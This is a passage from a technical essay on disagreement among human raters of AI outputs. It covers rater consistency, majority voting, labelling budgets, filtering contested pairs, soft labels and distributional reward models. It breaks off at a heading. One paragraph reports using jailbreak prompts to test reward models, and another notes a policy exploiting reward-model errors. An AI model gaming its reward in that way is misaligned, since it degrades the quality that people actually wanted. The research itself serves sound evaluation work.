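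In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. However, the paper measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, compared with their scores in general. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones could therefore look inconsistent.

When raters have no preference between two outputs, their choices can mislead a reward model if something irrelevant, such as the wording, sways many of them the same way. If the raters chose at random, the model would correctly learn that the outputs were about equally good.

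### How raters read

A rater's final choice does not show how they reached it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded part of that process by blurring the text on screen, so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three crowdworkers judged each of 1,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Agreement among the crowdworkers, measured by alpha, was 0.25, and their choices matched the original label 59% of the time.

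In 54% of trials, raters reread a section. They more often went back to the reply they eventually chose (38% of trials) than to the one they rejected (25%), and usually read the chosen reply last, perhaps to check their decision. This kind of rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while those who disagreed more often switched back and forth between the two replies.

Raters who disagreed also read slightly more slowly than raters who agreed (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315) and moved between sections a little more often. They read 57% of the words, about the same share as raters who agreed (58%), which counts against skimming as the cause of most disagreement. The slower reading and extra movement suggest hesitation, which fits a difficult trade-off better, although it would also fit a rater who had no preference and was looking for one.

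The differences are small and correlational. When one output is clearly better, raters may both do a quick final check and agree, so telling them to reread would not necessarily help. Having to uncover text with a mouse may also have changed how people read.

Skimming could still explain some of the disagreements that *Diverging Preferences* attributes to errors. Raters skipped more words towards the end of replies, especially in the reply they rejected. If a long reply contains an error in its last paragraph, one rater may see it and another may miss it.

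### What each cause implies for repair

Slips are the one cause of disagreement that closer checks on raters can fix. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. Each rater needs 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate of their consistency. Repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Contradictory answers to a repeated item suggest carelessness if the comparison is easy, but if it is close they may only mean that the rater has no firm preference.

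To reduce ambiguity, the developer has to change the question or the information that comes with it. If a prompt is unclear, raters need to know what the user wanted or have a way to report that they can't tell. If "helpful" is unclear, the developer can define it. Repeating items won't reveal a rater who always reads the word in an unusual way, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria. Xu and Jurgens point out that the same text can be clear under one question and ambiguous under another. A developer may therefore be able to keep a difficult item and ask a different question about it.

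When raters weigh flaws differently, the developer can set the weights in the instructions. A rule that accuracy comes before coverage would lead both raters in the example to choose summary B, but the label would then reflect the developer's priorities and no longer record what the second rater wanted. That loss seems acceptable where accuracy is at stake. It is harder to justify for length or format, where the second rater may want what many users want, and a developer may prefer to keep both votes and train on the split.

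Raters who have no preference need an option such as a tie. Adding one will not always raise measured agreement, because raters may disagree about when to call a tie, so developers have to specify in the instructions how small a difference counts as one. When raters form preferences on the spot, developers can show the same material in different words or in a different order. Choices that stay the same are safer to train on than choices that reverse.

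## Why does averaging more labels not remove ambiguity?

If one rater's choice is unreliable, a developer can ask several raters about the same comparison and keep the majority label, the output that most of them chose. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this "does not resolve all the practical difficulties with ambiguity", but they still used the majority of three raters to decide which of two models had done better.

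The difficulties the researchers listed were practical. Honest raters struggled to be consistent, bad raters were hard to spot quickly, and results were hard to present. The researchers often checked their models by judging outputs themselves, because they knew they would do it honestly, but they were uneasy about publishing those judgements and did so only once.

### What extra votes change

Suppose a share p of all raters would choose output A over output B, and the developer asks n raters picked at random. The vote share, the fraction of those n who choose A, has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If p is 0.7, the vote share typically differs from p by about 14 percentage points with ten votes and 5 with 100.

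Extra votes give a more precise estimate of p, but they don't change it. Two new raters will still agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 58% here, however many people voted before them.

Adding votes does make the majority label more predictable. With three votes, A gets a majority if all three raters or exactly two choose it, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The table shows the chance that the majority chooses A for different numbers of votes.

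| Raters who favour A | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 21 votes | Agreement between two new raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 53% | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 97% | 58% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% | 82% |

Extra votes help a lot when raters clearly lean one way, but they don't help when raters are evenly split. If raters are split 52 to 48 in favour of output A, it takes about 2,400 votes to reduce the margin of error to two percentage points. The majority would then favour A about 97.5% of the time, but the developer would mainly have learned that raters are almost evenly divided.

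The value of a reliable majority label also depends on why the other raters chose B. If the 30% who chose B did so by mistake, the majority label is the right answer and removes their errors. But if they really prefer B, the label correctly identifies what the larger group prefers and discards the smaller group's preference.

Majority labels can make agreement look higher without anyone changing their mind. At p = 0.7, two panels of three raters produce the same majority label 66% of the time, and two panels of five do so 73% of the time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found this effect when comparing people's labels for texts with language models' labels. The models generally agreed more with the human majority than with individual people, even though the texts, instructions and model outputs were the same in both comparisons. The paper warns that higher agreement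 need not mean more accurate labels, because a majority can override a defensible minority reading.

The effect can also mislead readers who compare an AI judge with people. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. On average, 65% sided with the majority, and any two people agreed 56% of the time, close to the 55% that the formula gives. An AI judge matched the human majority 72% of the time. The 72% and 56% figures are not directly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than another individual. The paper also reports a fairer test, which removed one person at a time and compared both that person and the AI judge with everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84% of these comparisons.

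### Why extra votes do little to expose careless raters

Developers often check raters by measuring how often they match the majority. Suppose 95% of careful raters would choose A on each test comparison. A careful rater will then match the majority 95% of the time, and someone who clicks at random will match it 50% of the time. About seven comparisons are enough to tell the two apart, with roughly a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

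If only 70% of careful raters would choose A, the same test takes about 60 comparisons. More votes on each comparison make the majority label more certain, but a careful rater will still match it only 70% of the time. This is one of the difficulties that Ziegler and colleagues described, and averaging barely reduces it.

Developers can test raters on easy comparisons, as Scale AI did in 2019. These tests catch people who aren't reading, but they reveal little about how carefully someone judges a close pair.

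### Three votes per comparison in 2020

OpenAI's next study, by Stiennon and colleagues, is a rare direct test of averaging on preference labels. Some of the comparisons in its training data had several labels. On these, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time.

Whether five points is a large gain depends on what caused the disagreement. Two simple models both start from the 72% rate at which any two raters agreed, but they give very different predictions.

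The first model assumes that every comparison has a right answer and that everyone, including the researchers, finds it independently with the same probability q. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.72 when q = 0.83. At that value, a majority of three is right 92% of the time and agrees with a researcher 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78% of the time.

In the second model, 44% of comparisons are so clear that everyone agrees, and raters choose at random on the other 56%. Two raters again agree 72% of the time (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5). But combining votes doesn't make the labels more reliable, because the majority of three random votes is also random.

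| Votes combined | Every comparison has a right answer | Clear comparisons and coin flips | Observed agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 78% | 72% | 77% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% | not reported |
| Unlimited | 83% | 72% | not reported |

The observed 77% is much closer to the first model, so averaging probably removed real error. This calculation is only illustrative, because the researchers gave no margin of error for the 77% and other mixtures fit it equally well. For example, a fifth of the comparisons could have been coin flips if raters chose the right answer 87% of the time on the rest.

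It is also unclear whether the outvoted raters made mistakes. The first model gives the same numbers if 83% of people truly prefer one summary and 17% prefer the other. But Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired raters to reproduce it, so for their purposes any choice they would not have made was an error. A developer who wants to know what users like could not assume that the outvoted raters were wrong.

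Even in the first model, the gains from extra votes shrink quickly. Going from one vote to three adds six points, and unlimited further votes add only five more, because the researchers are right only 83% of the time. OpenAI usually preferred to have raters label new comparisons rather than add votes to existing ones.

### What a majority hides about strength of preference

A vote records which output a rater prefers, but not by how much. Suppose 55% of raters think A is better by one point, while 45% think B is better by three. A wins the vote, but B's average rating is higher by 0.45 × 3 − 0.55 × 1 = 0.8 points. Collecting more votes would only make the developer more confident in choosing A.

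*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each have 60% approval. The yes-or-no results are identical, but opinions on abortion may cluster at the extremes while opinions on traffic stay near the middle.

They also measured how useful it is to record the strength of people's opinions. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and the researchers tried to predict the spread of answers in one half of the group from the answers of a few people in the other half. When they reduced the answers to yes or no, a trained model needed about as many people as a simple average did. With five-point answers it needed 44% fewer people, and with the full scale 54% fewer. Asking how strongly people hold an opinion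 can therefore partly replace asking more people, at least when the aim is to learn the full range of opinion. The study did not test preference labels for model outputs.

#### Hidden context and the Borda count

The same loss of information affects a reward model trained on many people's choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not in the reward model's input. The most obvious example is the rater's identity, and others are the rater's mood and the instructions they had.

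They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. The developer asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer to see something else, while a minority need the information to work out how to afford college. The reward model has no data on users' incomes, so it learns that the information is unwelcome.

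Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the standard Bradley-Terry method ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers a given output to another. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal coverage of every pair and a model flexible enough to give each output any score.

With only two outputs, the Borda count favours whichever one wins the vote. With more, it can overrule the majority. Suppose 55% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A:

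| Output | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% |

Most raters prefer A to B, and A also beats C, but the reward model gives B the highest score. B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But its score also depends on which other outputs were in the data. If the developer had left out C, A would have scored highest.

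They also proved that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the 55-to-45 example, if the majority preferred A by three points and the minority preferred B by one, the average would favour A, but every vote would be the same as before. A method that uses only the votes must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

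An exception occurs when the variation from hidden context is independent for each output and has the same distribution for all of them. Under mild conditions, the reward model will then rank outputs by their average value. Random slips may well behave like this. A split preference over length does not, because it raises the scores of all long outputs for some raters and lowers them for others. Likewise, in the voting calculations, extra labels are good at removing random error but poor at resolving stable differences.

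The average strength of preference may not be the right target for a developer. People may exaggerate to get their way, and one person's "three points" may be a stronger preference than another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Researchers tested the effect of mixing labels that answer different questions, using Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful reply. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 4% of these prompts, compared with 25% for a model trained on both sets. More labels from the same mixture would not have helped, because the training data did not show which question each rater had answered.

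The researchers then trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply. The ranges were widest, relative to the differences between replies, when the two sets were combined, so the models could detect the conflict without it being labelled in the data. Judging replies by the low end of the range cut the 25% to 13% for the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

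### What happens with 50 or 100 labels per item

The most direct way to test whether disagreement fades with more labels is to collect a very large number of them for the same items. The best-known studies that do this concern natural language inference, in which people read one statement and judge whether a second follows from it. This task has a clearer notion of a correct answer than preference labelling does, so extra labels seem more likely to settle disagreements.

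Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed each of 500 pairs of statements to 50 crowdworkers, who used a slider to mark how likely the second statement was to be true. They removed raters whose answers were out of line with everyone else's and some who had given too few answers, which left 496 pairs with about 39 labels each.

If disagreement were just noise around a true answer, the labels for each pair should form a single bell curve. The researchers fitted two models to most of the labels, one with a single curve and one that could use several. They tested both on ten labels per pair that they had held back. For 20% of pairs, the second model found another cluster containing more than a fifth of the labels, and the extra clusters generally helped to predict the held-back labels. On one pair, raters disagreed about whether "swatting"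 something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single cluster, so an average was a fair summary of their labels.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether raters disagreed because they lacked context. They showed people two words, then the sentences containing them, then a full paragraph. Disagreement rose at each step, from a variance of 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Tiredness from reading longer texts could explain some of this increase, but it should scatter answers rather than divide them into clusters. The evidence for separate clusters was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

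In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items to create a dataset called ChaosNLI. Two of its three parts contain items on which only three of five earlier raters had agreed. In the third part, people choose the likelier of two explanations for how one event led to another.

Their results include clear successes for averaging. Three of the five original raters said that if a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, it follows that she is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters said that this might or might not be true. The new majority overturned the old label for 25% and 32% of items in the two contested parts, and for 11% in the third part, where the old label came from one person.

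Raters stayed split on other items. For one, they read a description of a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached and judged whether the person was "falling to safety". Fifty raters said yes and fifty said it was impossible to tell.

Careless work is unlikely to explain this. Nie and colleagues required raters to pass an entry test and a training round. For a tenth of the raters' later items, they used examples on which more than 95% of people had agreed, and they blocked anyone who scored below 75% on these. Accuracy settled at around 92%.

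They then gave 200 items from each part to new raters, collecting another 100 labels per item. The two groups divided in very similar proportions, which shows that the splits were a stable feature of the items. But the majority labels differed for 3% of items in the two-way part, and for 6% and 14% in the contested parts. When opinion is almost evenly divided, two sets of 100 labels may have different majorities.

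### Evidence from model outputs

Preference datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have too few votes per pair to distinguish an even split from a moderate preference for one response. More recent studies offer less direct evidence.

Raters can agree about how two outputs differ and still disagree about which is better. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two replies, and all of them said that reply A was more qualified and reply B more direct. Two preferred A overall and five preferred B. Seven votes are too few to show how popular directness is, since they are compatible with anything from an even split to 85% favouring B. More raters would narrow that range, but they would not show that the two people who valued caution had made a mistake. This is a single case that the researchers chose to make the point.

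In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to messages about mental health. All three had similar training and used the same scoring guide, but on a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single rater's scores was between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the quality they were judging. They disagreed most about replies to messages on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent approach: one put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third emphasised culture.

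A standard formula predicts how much averaging helps with ratings like these. If one rater's scores have reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). The average of three psychiatrists' ratings would therefore have a reliability of between 0.22 and 0.56. The predicted reliability always approaches 1 as more raters are added. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by language models, uses the formula to plan for 12 ratings per drawing. Its figures imply a reliability of about 0.32 for one rating of creativity and 0.85 for the average of 12.

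Jafari and colleagues argue that a larger panel would not solve the problem. They are right if the problem is that psychiatrists disagree about what a good reply is. The average rating from a hundred psychiatrists would be very stable, but it might reflect a compromise that few of them would endorse.

Part of the disagreement may be less serious than it looks, however. The three raters differed consistently in harshness, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. On one quality, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which the researchers interpret as structured disagreement worse than chance. But a constant difference in harshness can make alpha negative even when raters rank every reply in the same order. If raters chose between two replies instead, that difference would no longer affect the results, but they would still disagree over what matters most.

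*Whose Gold?* compares MultiPref's crowdworkers with its experts on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. The paper treats this as a difference between the groups, but chance could produce a similar figure, because two matching votes are weak evidence of what a group thinks. If 80% of crowdworkers and 80% of experts favoured the same reply in every pair, the groups would still choose opposite winners on 11% of the pairs where both were unanimous.

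Averaging over many pairs can show which model people prefer overall, even when individual labels are unreliable, as long as the models are not too close. In the study, ranking the six models in MultiPref by win rate gave the same order whichever group's labels the researcher used. Switching groups moved each model's win rate by less than three points. The paper estimates that with ten models in the same range, switching groups would change the order 86% of the time.

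### Why shared biases survive

All the calculations in favour of averaging assume that raters make their mistakes independently. If most raters tend to make the same mistake, adding votes makes the majority more likely to make it too. On a comparison where only 40% of raters would choose the better output, a majority of three chooses it 35% of the time and a majority of five 32% of the time. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described how larger juries do better when each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and worse when each is more likely to be wrong.

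Even a modest correlation between raters' errors limits how much averaging can help. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is c, averaging n raters reduces noise only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent raters would. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 raters are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and no number of raters is equivalent to more than five.

A majority vote among three raters does not correct for a shortcut that at least two of them use, and the effect can be large. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared summaries of 1,024 Reddit posts by the majority vote of three raters, who seemed to check mainly for copied sentences. Copying the first three sentences of a post beat the human-written summary 97% of the time.

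Reliability statistics don't reveal this kind of problem, because the formula for averaged ratings counts everything raters have in common as signal. A shared shortcut therefore makes the scores look more reliable. Ziegler's team found the problem by looking at the summaries and comparing the raters' choices with their own.

AI judges may be especially prone to shared errors because many learned from similar data. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgements of advertising in chatbot replies, combined the votes of eight AI judges with no special training for the task. Their majority vote predicted people's choices less well than a single judge trained on human preferences, even though that judge was built on a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B.

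*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports a test in which three AI judges each compared the same 2,351 pairs of replies. All three disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. But each pair had only one human vote, and if that voter chose the reply most people would consider worse, three good judges would all disagree with the vote. The researchers therefore do not call this evidence of shared error. When they averaged over many votes to compare whole AI systems, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion among 23 pairs of systems, which suggests that much of the apparent overlap in the judges' errors came from noise in the human votes.

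## What should be done with comparisons on which raters disagree?

When raters split on a comparison, a developer can pay for more votes on it, label new pairs instead, drop it, or train on the share of votes each output received. For training data, a fixed budget is usually best spent on labelling many new pairs once each. Dropping comparisons helps mainly when their labels are close to random or worse, and training on vote shares is useful when the developer already has several votes per pair.

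### A worked budget

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large labelling project, puts the cost of a labelled pair at between $0.10 and $0.70. At 50 cents each, $1,500 buys 3,000 labels. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently finds it 83% of the time. Two raters would then agree on about 72% of comparisons, which matches the agreement between raters in OpenAI's 2020 study.

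To compare the four policies, count each correct label as +1 and each wrong one as −1. Wrong labels cancel correct ones, so the average label is worth 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66. Errors weaken the pattern that the reward model has to detect, but the random scatter around it stays about the same, and a pattern half as strong takes four times as many labels to detect. A set of labels is therefore worth roughly this many error-free ones:

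number of pairs × (average label)² / (average squared label)

The approximation suits a simple model in which many features of an output each have a small effect on the choice. When vote shares are used as labels, each label is the average of the three votes, with a right vote counted as +1 and a wrong vote as −1, so a pair that two of three raters get right has a label of 1/3.

| Policy | Pairs used | Accuracy of labels | Worth in error-free labels |
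|---|---|---|---|
| One vote on each of 3,000 pairs | 3,000 | 83% | about 1,300 |
| Three votes on each of 1,000 pairs, train on the majority | 1,000 | 92% | about 720 |
| Three votes on each of 1,000 pairs, train on the vote share | 1,000 | 83% for each vote | about 700 |
| Three votes on each of 1,000 pairs, drop any split pair | 580 | 99% | about 560 |

In this example, labelling new pairs is almost twice as valuable as collecting three votes per pair, however those votes are used. Dropping split pairs gives the worst result because the majority label is still correct on 83% of them. Vote shares do no better than majority labels only because the example treats all disagreement as error.

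The result also assumes that new pairs cost almost nothing to create, which is usually true when a language model writes the outputs. If each new pair cost more than about a dollar, perhaps because experts had to write the prompts, collecting three votes per pair would be a better use of the money.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached a similar conclusion about image labelling. They proved that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times if raters' accuracy is above a threshold. Their algorithm can estimate a rater's reliability even when no one else has labelled the same items. It trains a model on all the labels, uses the model's predictions to estimate how often each rater is wrong, gives less weight to unreliable raters and trains again. This works if each rater labels enough items and each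 image has a correct label. With preferences, a careful rater with unusual tastes could look like a careless one.

The best balance may also change with the size of the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared accurate labels costing $1 with weak labels costing 10 cents, on five two-way classification tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, and buying only accurate ones worked best with more than $1,024. Presumably, more weak labels add little once a model has seen plenty of examples.

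Repeat labels are still useful for checking raters and testing models. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, but took 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. To imitate normal practice, *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on one randomly chosen vote from the four that MultiPref has for each pair, but it tests against the majority. Extra votes are more worthwhile for a test set than for a training set because a test set is smaller and wrong labels in it make a good model look worse than it is.

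### Discarding contested pairs

In their 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues found little support for discarding weak labels. They used raters' confidence marks to estimate the level above which each rater's labels would match the researchers' 80% of the time. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than discarding them. Excluding raters with poorer agreement rates did not help either, although the researchers had already dismissed the weakest raters. They did, however, use only high-confidence labels to choose between finished reward models.

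Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took comparisons with more than one vote from the same dataset and built four training sets of 2,000 each: the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a balanced spread of agreement, and a random sample. The reward model trained on the balanced spread was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the least accurate.

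The choice of comparisons also affected which qualities the reward models' scores reflected. Gooding and Mansoor measured the rank correlation between each model's scores and experts' ratings of news summaries, where 1 means the same order. For relevance, the correlation was 0.74 after training on comparisons with a balanced spread of agreement and 0.51 after training on those with the highest agreement. For factual consistency, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.75 respectively. Raters may find it easy to agree about factual errors, in which case unanimous comparisons would contain more information about accuracy than about which content matters. Some of these differences could be chance, because the random sample also covered a range of agreement, but its correlations differed from those for the balanced spread (0.60 for relevance and 0.69 for factual consistency).

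#### When noise does the most damage

The main evidence for filtering comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They added known amounts of noise to comparisons of summaries and chatbot replies, treating a large reward model's choices as the correct answers. They then trained a small language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen outputs more probable relative to rejected ones without training a separate reward model.

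When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points reduced the trained model's win rate against the original model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of labels were wrong.

Gao and colleagues then kept only the pairs on which the Bradley-Terry model gave the preferred output at least an 80% chance of winning, a score gap of at least 1.39. This removed more than half of the data but consistently improved results when errors were concentrated on close pairs. It did not help when errors were spread evenly over all pairs, and a 99% threshold made results worse by removing too much data. Developers would probably see smaller gains in practice, because the confidence estimates came from the same reward model that defined the correct answers.

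The formula from the budget example may explain why filtering helped here but not in 2020. If every label has equal weight, adding a small batch of weaker labels helps only when their average value is more than half that of the existing labels. Existing labels that are 80% accurate have an average value of 0.6, so the new ones need an average value above 0.3, which corresponds to an accuracy above 65%. OpenAI's low-confidence labels may have been that accurate, but labels on nearly tied pairs in the simulation would not have been.

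#### Labels that are probably wrong

Real datasets contain some poor labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and averaged the score gap between the chosen and rejected replies. In about a quarter of pairs, the rejected reply scored higher on average, even though the models had been trained on those labels. In one such pair, "That's a tough one" had been chosen over a paragraph of advice on how to study for a test.

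The researchers sorted the pairs by this gap and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the bottom 20% did worse than chance, and those trained on the next 20% were right about half the time. The model trained on only the top 10% overfitted, so those pairs were not the best training set on their own. Reversing the worst labels made those pairs useful for training.

Reversing a label because ten reward models all predict the opposite is risky when raters are split. Models trained on the same labels will tend to predict the majority's preference, so the label could be a mistake or a minority's considered choice. In the second case, reversing it would record a rater who disagrees with the majority as agreeing with it.

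More recent tests show that the benefit of filtering depends on the quality of the original labels:

- *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs whose label an independent reward model disputed. This improved Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on almost all benchmarks. Some of the labels came from GPT-4's scores, which often gave both replies the same number.
- *WorldPM* (2025) filtered data from two question-and-answer websites. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora data but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for StackExchange data.
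- *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 12 million uncurated pairs added almost nothing to a smaller starting set. With 290,000 curated pairs, a reward model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.
- *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that performance plummeted after removing the 90% of pairs with the smallest difference in score.
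- *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained models by DPO on sets of 5,000 pairs and got better results from pairs with large score gaps. It recommends starting with these pairs instead of discarding the harder ones.

The Skywork result limits the case for buying new pairs, since more labels help only if they contain enough information. But these studies mostly filtered pairs by a model's scores rather than by how people had voted, so they are better evidence for removing wrong labels than for removing pairs on which careful raters disagree.

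### Training on the vote share

A developer who already has several votes on a pair can use the vote share as the training target, often called a soft label. Let v be the share of raters who chose output A, and d the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. Training minimises

−v log σ(d) − (1 − v) log(1 − σ(d))

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater chooses A. The slope of this expression is σ(d) − v, so training stops pushing when the predicted probability equals the vote share. The score gap at that point is log(v / (1 − v)), which is 0.20 for a 55-to-45 vote and 2.20 for a 90-to-10 vote.

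A majority label sets v to 1 in both cases, so the slope never reaches zero and training keeps pushing the scores apart as if every rater had chosen A. When the gap reaches 0.20, the push is still 0.45, down from 0.50 at the start.

Training on each vote as a separate example has the same effect as training on the vote share, because 55 examples favouring A and 45 favouring B give the same average gradient as a 55% target for A. Labelling each pair only once can also preserve disagreement. If raters would split 55 to 45 on many similar pairs, about 55% of the single labels will favour one kind of output, and the reward model can learn the split from the whole set.

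Vote shares are imprecise when there are few votes. If 70% of all raters favour A, three raters picked at random will all choose it 34% of the time, making the target 100%. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary vote to each side. A 3-to-0 vote then becomes 4 to 1, and the target gap is 1.39 instead of infinite.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared majority labels with vote shares on Llama 3 models. With a 3-billion-parameter model, majority labels were more accurate on RewardBench with MultiPref data (75.9% against 71.7%), but vote shares were more accurate with HelpSteer3 data (79.4% against 77.7%). On a separate benchmark of human preferences, vote shares did slightly better with both datasets.

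Vote shares had a clearer advantage in how closely the predicted probabilities matched human choices. For MultiPref, the average squared error on the human-preference benchmark was 0.236 with vote shares and 0.295 with majority labels. For HelpSteer3, it was 0.267 with vote shares and 0.285 with majority labels. Fang and colleagues also used the MultiPref reward models to train a small language model by reinforcement learning. With majority labels, the language model's quality soon fell as it learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Its quality held up better with vote shares. A larger reward model scored quality in this test, so the result is indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

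Soft labels are less suitable for questions with a definite answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares soft labels with yes-or-no labels for models that judge individual steps in a solution. Each soft label was the share of eight attempts to finish the problem from that step that succeeded. Once unreliable labels had been filtered out, yes-or-no labels worked substantially better. A correct step is correct even if only five of the eight attempts succeed, so a label of 0.63 misrepresents it.

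### Reward models that predict disagreement

An ordinary reward model learns the same score gap between two outputs whether raters find them about equally good or half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. A distributional reward model can distinguish these cases because it predicts a range of scores for each output.

*Diverging Preferences* first showed that ordinary reward models have trouble with pairs on which raters disagree. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores, scored the two replies an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, and still 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions.

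The researchers then trained two kinds of distributional model, both based on Llama 3 8B. The first predicts a mean and a variance for each reply. A difference of less than 0.5 between two replies counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model is trained to match its predicted probabilities of these answers to the raters' votes. The second predicts the share of raters who would give a reply each score from 1 to 5, and flags the reply as contested when it predicts that both 1 and 5 are likely.

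The table shows how well each model predicted individual votes and how well it identified pairs with severe disagreement. The second measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a random pair with severe disagreement above a random pair without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
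| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share of raters giving each score | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional models scored about 0.16 higher than Bradley-Terry models on both datasets. With scores of 0.615 and 0.648, they would still rank the wrong pair as more contested over a third of the time. That may be good enough to choose which comparisons should get extra votes, but not to discard pairs automatically.

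The second row also shows a limit of soft labels. Training on every vote made the MultiPref model less confident even when raters agreed, lowering its average probability for the preferred reply from 0.79 to 0.67. The training did not make contested pairs easier to spot. In theory, soft labels should shrink the score gap most where votes are split, but only if the model can predict from the text which pairs will split raters.

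Fang and colleagues also point out that pairwise choices alone are not enough to determine the means and variances, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by asking two extra questions about each reply, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good.

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are −1 and 1 on the score scale. If 84% of raters call a reply acceptable and 16% call it good, its mean score is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If 69% call another reply acceptable and 31% call it good, its mean is also 0 but its standard deviation is 2, so raters disagree more about the second reply.

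With MultiPref data and an AI judge answering the two questions, accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4%, up from 71.7% for the vote-share model. On the human-preference benchmark, it fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The gain on RewardBench may therefore come partly from copying a capable AI judge. We would learn more about disagreement from a test in which people answered the questions.

### Using the strength of preference

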